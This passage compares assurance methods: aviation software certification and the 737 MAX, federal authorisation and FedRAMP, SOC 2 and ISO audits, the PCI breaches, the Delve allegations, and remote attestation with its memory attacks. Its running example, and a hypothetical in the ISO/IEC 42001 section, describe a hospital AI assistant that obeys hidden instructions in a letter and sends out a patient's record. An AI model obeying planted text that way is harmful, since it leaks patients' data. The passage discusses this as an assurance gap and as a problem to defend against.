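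Aviation authorities start with the whole product. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for the design of an aircraft, an engine or a propeller, and considers software only as part of the equipment it runs on. An instrument such as an altimeter can be approved on its own, but the aircraft maker needs a further approval to install it.

Most developers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, a document published in 2011 by RTCA, an American body that writes aviation standards. Engineers first analyse what would happen to the aircraft if a given function failed. They rate the worst effect from "catastrophic" to "no safety effect", and the rating determines the software's level, from A down to E. Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E. The same navigation program could need level A in one aircraft and level C in another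 that has an independent backup.

The objectives cover planning, requirements, design, code and testing. At level A, for example, tests must show that every condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself. If the software allows the brakes to engage only when the wheels are turning *and* the aircraft is on the ground, the tests must show that changing each condition alone can change the result. DO-178C covers developers' mistakes but not attacks, for which the industry has separate guidance.

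Producing all this evidence again each time an aircraft uses the same operating system would be wasteful. The FAA's 2004 advisory circular *Reusable Software Components* described how a developer can get credit for earlier work. The FAA must first approve the component as part of a real project, such as a new flight display. It may then send the developer a letter accepting the component for reuse.

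For each objective, the developer must state whether the component's evidence earns full, partial or no credit. An operating system's developer might earn full credit for reviewing the source code but only partial credit for testing, because timing depends on each customer's computer. The customer must supply the missing evidence and show that the aircraft meets the developer's assumptions. If the developer changes the software, or the customer uses it in a way the developer didn't foresee, the credit may no longer apply.

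This resembles composite evaluation, with the developer's data serving the same purpose as the chip's guide. The main difference is that a chip maker can obtain a certificate before anyone has designed a card, whereas the FAA first wants to see the software working in a particular piece of equipment.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

An aircraft's certificate covers the whole design, but no single person examines all of it. The approval of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 shows that an authority can certify a design without understanding it as a whole.

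Boeing designed the original 737 in the 1960s. When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft, the rules let it concentrate on the changed parts and those the changes affect. The 737 MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which altered how it handled in some manoeuvres. Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

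In the first design, MCAS operated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. It also removed the requirement for a second signal from an acceleration sensor, so a single faulty sensor for the angle between the wing and the airflow could activate MCAS. This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, the pilots lost control, and 346 people died.

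The software did what its requirements specified. DO-178C gives assurance that a program meets the requirements set by the aircraft's designers, so even perfect compliance would not have prevented the accidents. The mistake was in the analysis of the aircraft, where Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract an unwanted MCAS activation. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed Boeing's assumptions in September 2019 and reported that its simulator tests had not included the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time.

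The FAA asked experts from NASA, nine other aviation authorities and its own staff to review the certification. Their panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the certification documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Information about MCAS was spread over many documents, which Boeing had not consistently updated as the design changed. The FAA had also delegated much of the detailed checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. The FAA's own specialists knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

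The panel recommended that authorities review a modified aircraft from the top down, including how a change affects other systems and the crew. This is difficult, and there are good reasons to delegate checks and review only parts of a design. A modern airliner is too complicated for a few officials to check in full, and much of the 737's design had been in service for decades. But someone still has to check how each function works across all the parts it involves, and nobody at the FAA did this for MCAS.

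Because the FAA was responsible for the whole aircraft, it could also demand changes to the whole. Before the MAX could return to service in the United States from November 2020, the FAA required Boeing to make MCAS compare two sensors and limit how often it could activate, and required pilots to take new training. A laboratory that had certified only the sensor could not have required any of these changes.

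### Authorisation to operate

US federal agencies apply a similar idea to computer systems. Before an agency switches on a new system, a senior official must sign an authorisation to operate, accepting the remaining risk on the agency's behalf. The authorisation isn't a certificate in the sense used here, because the agency is judging a system that it will run itself.

The procedure comes from NIST's Risk Management Framework. The agency first draws an authorisation boundary around everything the official will be responsible for. It estimates how much harm a failure could cause, then selects security measures (called controls) from a NIST catalogue and puts them in place. An assessor checks whether the controls work, and the official reads the results and decides whether to authorise the system. The agency must then keep monitoring it. The controls include staff training, locks and emergency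 plans as well as technology, so an authorisation covers much more of a system in use than a product certificate does.

An agency doesn't have to provide every control itself. Suppose it runs a program for benefit claims on a commercial cloud service. The provider guards the building and destroys old disks, so the agency's system *inherits* those controls. Other controls are shared. For example, the provider may offer a tool that records who opened which file, but the agency has to turn it on and read the records. Only the agency can decide which of its staff should see a claimant's medical history.

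The US government created FedRAMP in 2011 so that the same cloud service would not have to be assessed again for every agency. An independent assessor checks the service against a common list of controls, and other agencies can then reuse the results. The 2023 list for systems whose failure would cause moderate harm has 323 controls. Under a law passed in December 2022, an agency should presume that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate, but its own official still has to authorise the system that uses the service.

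The list of each side's responsibilities resembles the guide that comes with a smartcard's chip, but a second laboratory does not necessarily test the combination by attacking it. If the agency misunderstands a shared control, and each side thinks the other is monitoring the records, both may describe their own part accurately while nobody monitors them. A careful assessor would notice this, but a hurried one might copy the provider's description without checking it.

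An authorisation boundary also excludes other systems that have their own authorisation, even if the systems constantly exchange data. Agencies usually make agreements about such connections, but an official responsible for one system has limited insight into the other. If a record passes through three authorised systems, a different official may therefore be responsible for it in each, with no one responsible for its entire path.

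### Depth or coverage

Supporters of component certification can cite smartcards as a success. *Cybersecurity Certification* (2020), ENISA's draft of the EUCC, credits the Common Criteria with having raised the security of passports, bank cards and the devices that record lorry drivers' hours. A laboratory can spend months attacking one small chip, and dozens of card makers then benefit from the results. No hospital or agency could afford to repeat that work, and few would have the equipment.

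ECSO (2022), a European cybersecurity industry association, goes further and argues that cloud services, connected factories and even cars have grown too complex to certify as a whole unless their makers build them from parts that already have certificates. The argument convincingly explains why assessors of large systems have to reuse earlier work, but it doesn't show that reuse is enough. The examples also fit the network model better than the layered one, and the Common Criteria offers no technique for combining results for networks.

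The case for judging the whole system is that some dangers appear only when its parts work together. Testing the sensor, the software or the stabiliser alone could not have revealed the problem with MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, because each was dangerous only in combination with the others and with a surprised crew. An authority that approves the whole system can also refuse it, and is clearly responsible if the system later fails.

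Assessing a whole system spreads attention thinly. The official who signs an authorisation to operate will never test a chip directly, and may have only a few days to read hundreds of pages that others wrote. Computer systems also change faster than aircraft, so an approval of the whole can be out of date within weeks. Large assessments tend to be divided among specialists for the same reasons that products are divided into components, and their separate results then have to be combined, much as component approvals do.

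An approved part can most safely count towards the whole when it is the version the first assessor examined, the evidence is recent, and the next assessor can see and check the assumptions. Somebody must also test the combination. Composite evaluation meets all of these conditions on paper, which is probably why high-security smartcards depend on it so heavily. It does so by covering only products with clear bottom and top layers, made by companies willing to share confidential reports with each other's laboratories.

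The hospital is in a worse position than a card maker. It can read the server chip's certificate, certification report and security target, but it has no right to the handover report and no second laboratory to use it. If the server's manufacturer followed the chip's guide, the certificate is good evidence that a thief couldn't easily extract the keys stored in the chip. The hospital would have to ask the manufacturer whether it followed the guide, and rely on the answer.

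## What does a certificate held by a company cover?

The hospital's other two documents, the host's SOC 2 report and the supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, cover how people run a company, for example who gets a password and who approves software changes. These practices matter because careless people can leak data even when the product is good.

### SOC 2 is an accountant's opinion

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced SOC reports in 2011. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, they are for customers of companies that look after other people's data, such as cloud providers and payroll processors. Only a firm of certified public accountants may sign one. Software vendors promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours, but the accounting profession never uses that word for a SOC 2 examination.

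The accountant gives an opinion. An unqualified opinion means the accountant concluded that the company described its system fairly and that its controls were suitable, in all material respects. A qualified opinion makes an exception for a stated problem. If the problems are widespread, the opinion is adverse, though the company has still "had a SOC 2". An accountant who can't get enough evidence may decline to give an opinion.

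The company first writes a description of its system, covering what the service does and which people, software and premises it involves. The AICPA publishes criteria in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Reports normally cover security, and the company chooses whether to add the others. A hospital would also want confidentiality and privacy, and should check that the accountant tested them.

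The criteria are general. One requires, roughly, that only authorised people can get into the system. The company chooses its own controls to meet this criterion, such as a quarterly review of every account, and the accountant judges whether they are adequate. Two hosts can therefore hold clean reports on quite different controls, much as two products can share an EAL and protect against different threats.

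In a Type 1 report, the accountant considers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Suppose the host's rule is to close a departing employee's account within a day. For Type 1, the accountant reads the rule and confirms that the host has a procedure for it. For Type 2, the accountant also picks some of the people who left during the period and checks when the host closed each account.

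The accountant usually checks a sample. If the host forgot to close the accounts of 5% of a large number of leavers and the accountant checks 25 leavers, the chance of finding no open accounts is 0.95<sup>25</sup>, or about 28%. If the host forgot 10%, the chance is about 7%. A clean result is decent evidence against frequent lapses, but the sample can easily miss rare ones, and an attacker may need only one open account.

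When the accountant finds a lapse, they record it as an "exception" in the section of the report that lists the tests. The opinion can still be unqualified if the accountant thinks other controls made up for the lapse. Someone who reads only the opinion will not see the exceptions.

### Subcontractors and customers

The hospital's host probably rents its computers from a larger cloud company. Under the inclusive method, the host's description includes this subcontractor's controls, and the accountant tests them too. Under the more common carve-out method, the host names the subcontractor's services and lists the kinds of controls it expects the subcontractor to have, but the accountant does not test those controls. The accountant does check how the host monitors the subcontractor, for example whether anyone reads the subcontractor's own SOC 2 report. That report may in turn carve out another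 company.

The customer also gets a list of operating assumptions, which the AICPA calls complementary user entity controls. For example, the host might assume that the hospital tells it when an employee leaves. If the hospital doesn't, the former employee's account stays open, but the accountant's opinion is still correct.

In the case of the referral letter, the host's accountant had little reason to look at how the assistant treats hidden text, because the supplier wrote the assistant and the host only runs it.

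The accountant restricts a SOC 2 report to readers who know enough about the company and its service to understand it. Companies often publish a badge instead, or a SOC 3 report, a short public version without the detailed tests. If the period covered by the SOC 2 report ended in June and the hospital signs in December, the host may offer a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed since. The host's own managers write that letter, so ISO would class it as a declaration.

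### ISO/IEC 27001 and the company's own list

To get an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, an organisation first decides what its information security management system covers and writes a scope statement. A software company with offices in two cities may include only one office, or only the team that runs its payroll product. The scope appears on the certificate in a sentence or two. If it includes only the payroll team, a buyer of the company's other product can't rely on the certificate.

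The organisation then assesses its risks, decides which it can accept, and chooses controls for the rest. It must compare its choice with a list of 93 controls annexed to the 2022 edition. It records the result in a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs, why it needs them, whether they are in place, and why it left out any on the list. For example, a company that writes no software could leave out secure coding. The certificate refers to a particular version of the statement, but many companies keep the statement confidential, so a customer has to ask for it.

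Auditors from the certification body first study the company's documents, then interview staff and check records to see whether people work as the documents describe. The certificate normally lasts three years, with at least one audit each year. An auditor can object to a careless risk assessment or to a company that ignores its own rules. But the company sets its own threshold for acceptable risk, and an auditor can't refuse the certificate just because some customers would have set it lower.

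ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, has rules to keep people from mistaking such certificates for product certificates. Under the 2015 edition, a certification body must forbid its clients to put its mark on a product or packaging, or to use the mark in any other way that could suggest the product conforms. A company may state on the packaging that its management system is certified, but the statement must name the company, the standard and the certification body, and must not imply that the product is certified. A certification body that discovers misuse must act on it, if necessary by withdrawing the certificate.

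So the hospital's supplier may announce that it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but may not describe its assistant as "ISO/IEC 42001 certified". The two claims are similar enough that a salesperson could make the second by mistake.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management of AI

ISO and its sister organisation IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It has the same structure as ISO/IEC 27001, with a scope, a risk assessment, a statement of applicability and an annex of controls. Its 38 controls cover topics such as the quality of training data, the documentation of AI systems and dealings with suppliers. The main addition is an impact assessment, in which the organisation considers how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society.

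The standard sets no maximum error rate and lists no attacks that a model must withstand. Suppose the hospital's supplier tested its assistant against hidden instructions and found that it obeyed two in every hundred. The supplier might accept this in writing because a clerk would approve every outgoing message. The auditor would check that the right people made the decision and followed the company's procedure. If the hospital later switched off the approval step to save time, the assistant would still obey two in every hundred hidden instructions, and the certificate would be unaffected.

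There is good reason to certify management in this field because suppliers replace their models every few months, and a certificate for one exact model would be out of date almost as soon as it was issued. A management-system certificate stays valid when the model changes because it covers how the company decides on a new model and tests it, but it also stays valid if the new model behaves worse.

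In November 2024, Amazon Web Services announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from the certification body Schellman and published its scope. The certificate covered Amazon's procedures for managing AI in four services: Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use language models from several companies; Amazon Q Business, an assistant for office work; Amazon Textract, which reads scanned documents; and Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text. Amazon Rekognition, which analyses faces and objects in pictures, was not on the list. A company can extend its scope later, so the list in a press release may be out of date and a customer needs the current one.

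Even when a certificate names a service, it does not cover what a customer builds with that service. If a hospital built an assistant on Bedrock, the hospital would be responsible for writing the instructions, connecting the patient records and deciding whether the assistant may send e-mail. The auditors also did not assess how other companies had trained the models that Bedrock offers. One of those companies, Anthropic, announced its own ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, also from Schellman. Together, the two certificates are good evidence that both companies manage AI in an orderly way, but they do not show how often the model obeys a hidden instruction.

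The first certificates were issued before auditors had a specific standard to follow. ISO and IEC published one in July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, which adds to the general rules of ISO/IEC 17021-1. Certification bodies must show that their audit teams understand AI techniques and the harm that AI systems can do, and must allow enough time for the audit. They must also consider whether the client develops AI, provides it to others or only uses it. These requirements should make it harder for an auditor who knows only office security to approve an AI company, but the audit still doesn't test the model.

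### Two companies that passed and were breached

The longest public argument over what a company's assessment means concerns payment cards. Companies that handle cards have to follow PCI DSS, the payment card industry's data security standard, which is maintained by a council that five card companies founded. At a large shop chain or processor, an outside assessor usually checks compliance once a year and writes a report. The council doesn't certify any of these companies, though many people call them "PCI certified".

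Heartland Payment Systems processed card payments for American shops and restaurants. An assessor found it compliant in April 2008. In January 2009 Heartland disclosed that intruders had planted software in its network to record card data. That August, a federal indictment charged Albert Gonzalez and two others with stealing about 130 million card numbers. Robert Carr, Heartland's chief executive, told *CSO* magazine that the assessors' audits had been worthless and complained that the company had been led to think it was secure. Rich Mogull, a security analyst, answered in an open letter that Carr had confused compliance with security.

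Target, the American retailer, passed its assessment in September 2013. Between late November and mid-December, thieves took the details of about 40 million cards. According to a March 2014 reconstruction by Senate Commerce Committee staff, the thieves first stole the login of a contractor that worked on Target's refrigeration and heating. They then reached the checkout terminals and installed software that copied card data from the terminals' memory. Target's security software raised alarms, but the company apparently did not respond. Gregg Steinhafel, then its chief executive, pointed out that the breach had happened despite the certification.

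The council has replied in such cases that a company's compliance holds only for a given moment. Bob Russo, its general manager at the time, argued that a company can pass an assessment and fall out of compliance soon afterwards, for instance by installing new equipment carelessly. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant processors in March 2009. Ellen Richey, Visa's head of risk, said that month that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of the breach.

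Russo was right that an assessment describes a company only at a particular date. A shopper who takes "compliant in September" to mean "safe at Christmas" makes the same mistake as someone who treats an old product certificate as current. But Richey's observation is weaker than it sounds. Investigators arrive after a breach and check the company against more than 200 detailed requirements, so they will nearly always find one it had neglected. If a breach is taken as a sign that the company can't have been compliant, then no breach can ever be evidence against the standard.

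The Heartland dates are also awkward for the council. According to the indictment, the first break-in was at the end of December 2007, about four months before Heartland passed its assessment in April 2008. The attackers used SQL injection, which means typing database commands into a web form that expects ordinary text. The weakness they exploited therefore existed before the assessment. Either the assessor missed it, or the form was on a part of the network that the assessor did not have to examine.

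PCI DSS also had a gap. It required companies to encrypt card data sent over public networks, but not data sent within their own private networks, which is where Heartland's intruders intercepted it. Carr later promoted encryption all the way from the shop's terminal to the processor. Some of the blame therefore belongs to readers who treated an assessment made on a particular date as a promise, and some to the assessors and the standard.

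### Delve and the leaked reports

Nobody disputes that an assessor had assessed something at Heartland and Target, but the allegations against Delve, an American start-up, are of a different kind. Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and other audits, including ISO 42001, according to its AWS listing. Its founders dropped out of MIT in 2023, and investors later valued the company at $300 million, as MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reported in *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

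In December 2025 a few hundred of Delve's clients received an anonymous e-mail whose sender claimed that a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports had been public, and that the reports were fraudulent. A client using a pseudonym then compared notes with people at other client companies. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, published the results in March, accusing Delve of writing the auditors' conclusions itself and giving clients invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place.

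DeepDelver counted 575 leaked files: 81 ISO 27001 forms and 494 SOC 2 reports. One clumsy sentence about scanning devices for malicious software appears in 493 of the 494 reports. The press repeated this figure most, but by itself it proves little, because the sentence comes from the system description, which is the client's part of the report, and software vendors commonly offer clients a template for it.

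The accountant's part of the reports is a more serious problem. DeepDelver reported that the tests and their results were identical in all 259 Type 2 reports. According to every one, the accountant could not test the same four controls because the client had not had a security incident, changed its key staff or lost a customer. All 259 reports are also missing the same verb from the same sentence. Some drafts contained the accountant's final opinion before the client had filled in a description of its business.

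These patterns are hard to explain if accountants tested each company separately. A draft could have an innocent explanation, since an accountant might start from a standard text and correct it after doing the work. DeepDelver disputes this, saying that the final reports match the drafts apart from the signature, and gives comparisons for two named clients. The files can't show what any accountant did outside them. DeepDelver is also anonymous and openly angry with Delve, and wrote the analysis as an accusation.

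One of the 494 reports includes a detailed description that the client wrote itself. It states that the examination covered all five of the AICPA's categories, but according to DeepDelver, the tests in the same report covered only security. A reader could have noticed this mismatch without knowing anything about Delve.

Delve denies the allegations but does not dispute that there was a leak. After the December e-mail, its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told clients that human error had made public a document with links to draft audit reports, and assured them that their reports were valid. The Tech reported that on 3 April 2026 Kaushik and his co-founder called the published accounts the work of "a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", and said they relied on fabricated claims and on screenshots and data taken out of context. According to The American Bazaar, Delve says it is an automation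 platform and issues no audit reports. It says that clients choose their own auditors and that the supposed fake evidence consists of templates.

Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Delve's co-founder described this as "parting ways". Outsiders can infer little from this about whether the accusations against Delve are true.

### The lawsuit

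The dispute reached a federal court in Texas in April 2026, when Heidi White and Kristen Beltran brought a class action, *White et al v. Mercor.io Corporation et al*. Law360's *Aaron C. Christian (Dallas, TX)*, a list of one lawyer's cases, dates it to 5 April. The trade site ComplianceHub summarised the complaint. In March, attackers hijacked the publishing account of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source program, and released two malicious versions. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training material for AI companies, was among the thousands of companies affected. LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate through Delve, and the plaintiffs sued Mercor, Delve and LiteLLM's maker.

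The plaintiffs allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 reports. DeepDelver published the same total, so the complaint probably repeats its analysis rather than independently confirming it. ComplianceHub said in April that the allegations were unproven and that no court had found any defendant liable.

Proof that the documents were false would not settle the case either. The attackers stole the credentials needed to publish the poisoned versions, which were online for about 40 minutes. A company can lose its credentials this way even after an honest auditor has examined it for months. Mercor was also not a client of Delve, so the plaintiffs would have to connect a false report about LiteLLM with a theft from Mercor. It is uncertain whether a court will accept such an indirect link.

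### Misread or made up

Someone who misreads an accurate document can find out what it leaves out by reading it more carefully. Anyone who saw the date on Target's assessment, for example, could work out that it didn't cover December. But careful reading can make someone trust a fabricated document more, because a well-made forgery has a sensible scope, a recent period and a full set of tests. To detect the forgery, the reader has to look for evidence outside the document.

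Some reports fall between the two because a licensed accountant signed them but did too little work. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, told the Journal of Accountancy that with some firms "you can compare any five of their reports" and find them the same except for the client's logo. Many software vendors refer their clients to small accounting firms that sign large numbers of reports. An accountant who depends on these referrals has a reason not to be strict. O'Brien's firm competes with these accountants on price, so some of the criticism is commercial, but the accountants' conflict of interest is real.

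Buyers make this easier by not reading the reports. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, everyone usually moves on once the vendor has handed over its SOC 2 report. DeepDelver found that some large customers never opened the report, while stricter ones asked for the penetration test or the latest risk assessment behind it. DeepDelver's employer had no real documents to send them, which exposed the problem. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if such documents turn out to be flawed, the companies that relied on them may be the ones facing regulators.

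The accounting profession checks its members' work mainly through peer review, in which one firm inspects another's work. The Journal of Accountancy noted that the AICPA has given its reviewers guidance on the risks in SOC 2 work and is considering a quality mark for firms that do it well. For ISO certificates, a buyer can check whether a recognised body has accredited the certifier, and can look up many accredited certificates in IAF CertSearch, an international database.

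The hospital's quickest check is to look up the accounting firm in the state's licence register and phone it to ask whether it signed the host's report. The hospital can also ask how many people worked on the examination and for how long. If the firm's answers are convincing, the hospital can then check whether anyone on its staff is carrying out the listed controls that the host expects its customers to handle.

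## What does signed evidence from a running machine show?

Unlike any of the hospital's four documents, remote attestation can show which program is running on the server this morning. It can do this because the server sends signed evidence about its hardware and software whenever the hospital asks.

### Who checks what

Suppose the hospital wants to send a referral letter to an AI assistant on a rented server. The IETF calls the server the attester and the hospital the relying party. The hospital's computer first sends the server a nonce, which is an unpredictable random number. The server then produces the evidence by gathering measurements of its software, adding the nonce, and signing the result with a key that its chip protects.

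A verifier then checks the signature using an endorsement, the chip manufacturer's statement that the key belongs to a genuine chip. It checks the nonce so that nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one. It compares the measurements with reference values, the measurements that approved software should produce. The verifier reports its result, and the hospital applies its own policy to decide whether to send the letter.

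The hospital therefore has to trust whoever runs the verifier and chooses the reference values. Google Cloud offers a verifier for its own machines that uses the hardware makers' endorsements but Google's own reference values and policies, so a customer who wants protection from Google would be relying on Google for the check. In *Verifiable, private AI*, Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced an alternative verifier, run by Intel, for one Google service. This separates the verifier from the cloud provider, although Intel also makes the processors whose evidence it checks.

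### The measurement chain

A measurement is a hash, a short value calculated from a piece of software. Changing one byte of the software changes the hash, and with modern hash functions, nobody knows a practical way to write a different program with the same hash.

The chip stores measurements in a register that software can't set directly. Software can only extend it, by the rule

*r*<sub>new</sub> = H(*r*<sub>old</sub> ‖ H(*c*))

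Here *c* is the next component, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. The register starts at a fixed value *r*<sub>0</sub> when the machine is switched on. After two components it contains

*r*<sub>2</sub> = H(H(*r*<sub>0</sub> ‖ H(*c*<sub>1</sub>)) ‖ H(*c*<sub>2</sub>))

One short value thus depends on every component and on the order in which they started.

Each component has to measure the next one before starting it. In the IETF's example, start-up code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system. The bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel. If an attacker replaces the kernel, the bootloader adds the new kernel's hash to the record before that kernel runs. The malicious kernel can extend the register again, but it can't undo the entry. An attacker could instead replace the bootloader with one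 that records a false hash for the kernel, but the start-up code would already have recorded the altered bootloader.

Nothing measures the start-up code. The manufacturer has to vouch for it, and the IETF calls such a component a root of trust.

A customer who rents a server usually wants a chain of measurements that does not depend on the cloud company's software. Confidential computing makes this possible by having the processor encrypt the memory of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs the customer's programs, and stop the host's operating system from reading it. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor and its security firmware measure the virtual machine's initial contents, including the virtual machine's own firmware. That firmware then measures the kernel, and the chain continues to the serving software, which runs the AI model.

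*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a service whose evidence covers the virtual machine's image and the permitted settings for each software package inside it, including the package's hash, its start-up command and the storage it can use. If the evidence left out the start-up command, an operator could run the right program with a dangerous option switched on.

The chain can easily leave out the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. If the serving software loads any file it finds on disk, an operator can substitute another model without changing the evidence. To prevent this, the developer can put the expected hash of the weights into the measured software and have the software reject any file that doesn't match.

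### What a match leaves open

If the verifier accepts the evidence, the hospital has good reason to believe that a genuine chip of a known type loaded particular software. It doesn't learn whether that software has serious flaws, because the hash of a flawed version will still match if the maker approved that version.

An attacker who exploits the flaw after start-up may also leave the register unchanged, because the machine measured the program when loading it. A new nonce doesn't help, because it proves only that the chip signed the evidence recently. The IETF notes that a machine may have produced the measurements long before.

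What an outsider can learn from a match also depends on what the maker publishes. If the hospital's supplier publishes only a hash, the hospital can confirm that the server is running the supplier's version 4.2 but can't examine what that version does with patient records.

Remote attestation would not have stopped the assistant from sending out the patient's record. The chip, the serving software and the weights could all have matched their reference values. The assistant had permission to send messages, and the processor's encryption protects data only inside the machine.

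One response is to make every disclosure visible. The service in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* shows the user a signed declaration of what it sends out. In a test, the outgoing requests captured at an external receiver matched the declarations. A report to the service's provider omitted a secret from the conversation because the model had redacted it. If the model had failed to do so, the user would have seen the disclosure only after the secret had left the machine.

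Evidence can also be valid but come from the wrong machine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a client that checks both a service's identity and its attestation evidence. If the checks apply to different machines, an attacker's computer can receive the request, read it and forward it to the genuine service. The client gets the answer it expected and has no reason to suspect a leak. The two checks must therefore be tied to the same machine, for example by including the connection's encryption key in the evidence.

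### Evidence from the processor and the graphics processor

Most large AI models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs). The central processor's report on a virtual machine does not by itself cover GPUs, but NVIDIA's GPUs produce a separate report. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the GPU derives its signing key from a secret built into the chip and from measurements of its firmware. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from that key to the manufacturer, then checks whether the measurements match those expected for the GPU's firmware and driver.

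Signed evidence from a GPU covers only that component. A relying party can use it to establish that a genuine NVIDIA GPU is running in its protected mode with known firmware, but still has to find out which computer contains the GPU and which program is using it.

A combined report has to connect the two chips to one workload. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the relying party checks Intel's report on the virtual machine together with NVIDIA's report on the GPU. The GPU releases the keys for the protected session only after the chain of evidence passes, and the link between the chips is encrypted. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the encrypted link slows a language model with 8 billion parameters by under 7% and one with 70 billion by close to zero.

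The virtual machine can also check the GPU. In the service with signed disclosures, the model server starts only after a checking program has accepted the GPU's evidence. The checking program is part of the measured software, so a user who verifies the virtual machine doesn't have to examine the GPU separately. The user still has to trust that the checking program works and that the processor's evidence is genuine.

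### Apple's attempt at the whole chain

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone, is an ambitious attempt to cover everything between a user's device and a cloud model. In the original 2024 design, described in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the phone checks that a server's measurements match software listed in a public log before sending a request. It then encrypts the request with the public keys of servers that pass. Only those servers hold the private keys needed to decrypt it, so Apple's load balancers, which distribute requests among the servers, can't read it.

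The log is append-only, so Apple can't quietly remove a version later. Apple also promised to publish the software so that outside researchers can compare it with the log. The servers have no remote shell, the tool administrators usually use to log in to a running machine. Apple protects the model files with the same integrity mechanism as the code, so the chain includes the weights.

Apple promises to publish each version of the software within 90 days after it enters the log, so a phone may send data to software that outsiders haven't yet been able to examine. The log helps them discover a problem afterwards, but it does not guarantee that anyone has examined the software before it receives data.

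Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an analysis by a security company, praised parts of the design but warned that attestation gave users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owned the attestation keys. Apple designed the chip, wrote the software and issued the servers' certificates. If Apple certified a dishonest server, a phone would have trouble detecting it.

In a SOC 3 report for the year to July 2025, the accounting firm EY concluded that Apple's controls over preparing and certifying the servers were effective. Each server has to pass five checks before it gets a certificate. EY did not examine the physical security provided by three companies that house some of the servers, and gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services. The examination also excluded phones, requests that Apple passes to ChatGPT, and the accuracy of answers. The report therefore supports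 one of the assumptions behind the signed evidence, that certificates go only to the right machines.

In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the service would also run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. EY's report covers an earlier period and does not include these machines. For components that could leak user data if an attacker took them over, Apple now requires evidence from at least two roots of trust made by independent companies. Google contributes its Titan security chip. It also worked with Apple on open-source software for the host computers, according to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*.

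The two roots of trust partly answer Trail of Bits' objection, because one chip maker's mistake no longer compromises the whole chain. Apple still decides which software its phones accept. It also said it would phase in the new service's full protections over the summer, so some of the protections it announced were not yet in place.

Google has a similar service, Private AI Compute, and commissioned the security company NCC Group to review it. NCC Group (2025) reported limits on its coverage of several components, including the attestation between the servers that receive requests and those that run the model. A user who wants to rely on the review for that connection would need to read those limits first.

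### Attacks on protected memory

All of this evidence depends on the signing keys staying secret. In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server defeats its memory protection. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* put the cost of the equipment at under $50 for Battering RAM and about $1,000 for WireTap.

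Battering RAM and WireTap worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended the threat to the newer DDR5 and to current confidential virtual machines from Intel and AMD. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's own system rated as fully trusted and up to date. The key let them sign false evidence for software running without any protection.

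The researchers also presented a report from another computer's NVIDIA GPU as if it came from their own machine. A language-model service then passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running outside protected memory. The experiment shows that a GPU's genuine report proves little about the computer around it. It doesn't show that a combined report fails when the processor's key is safe, because the researchers had already broken the processor's attestation.

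Each Intel server has its own key, so stealing one doesn't reveal the others. But the electronic test equipment maker Keysight (2025) pointed out that a verifier cannot tell whether the evidence was signed with a stolen key. Until someone discovers the theft and revokes the key, a thief can use it to impersonate a trusted machine from anywhere.

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel reaffirmed that its protection did not cover physical attacks of this kind. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no fix. Intel had also told the researchers that it could not repair the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the advice after WireTap was to keep servers in physically secure places and to choose cloud providers with good physical security.

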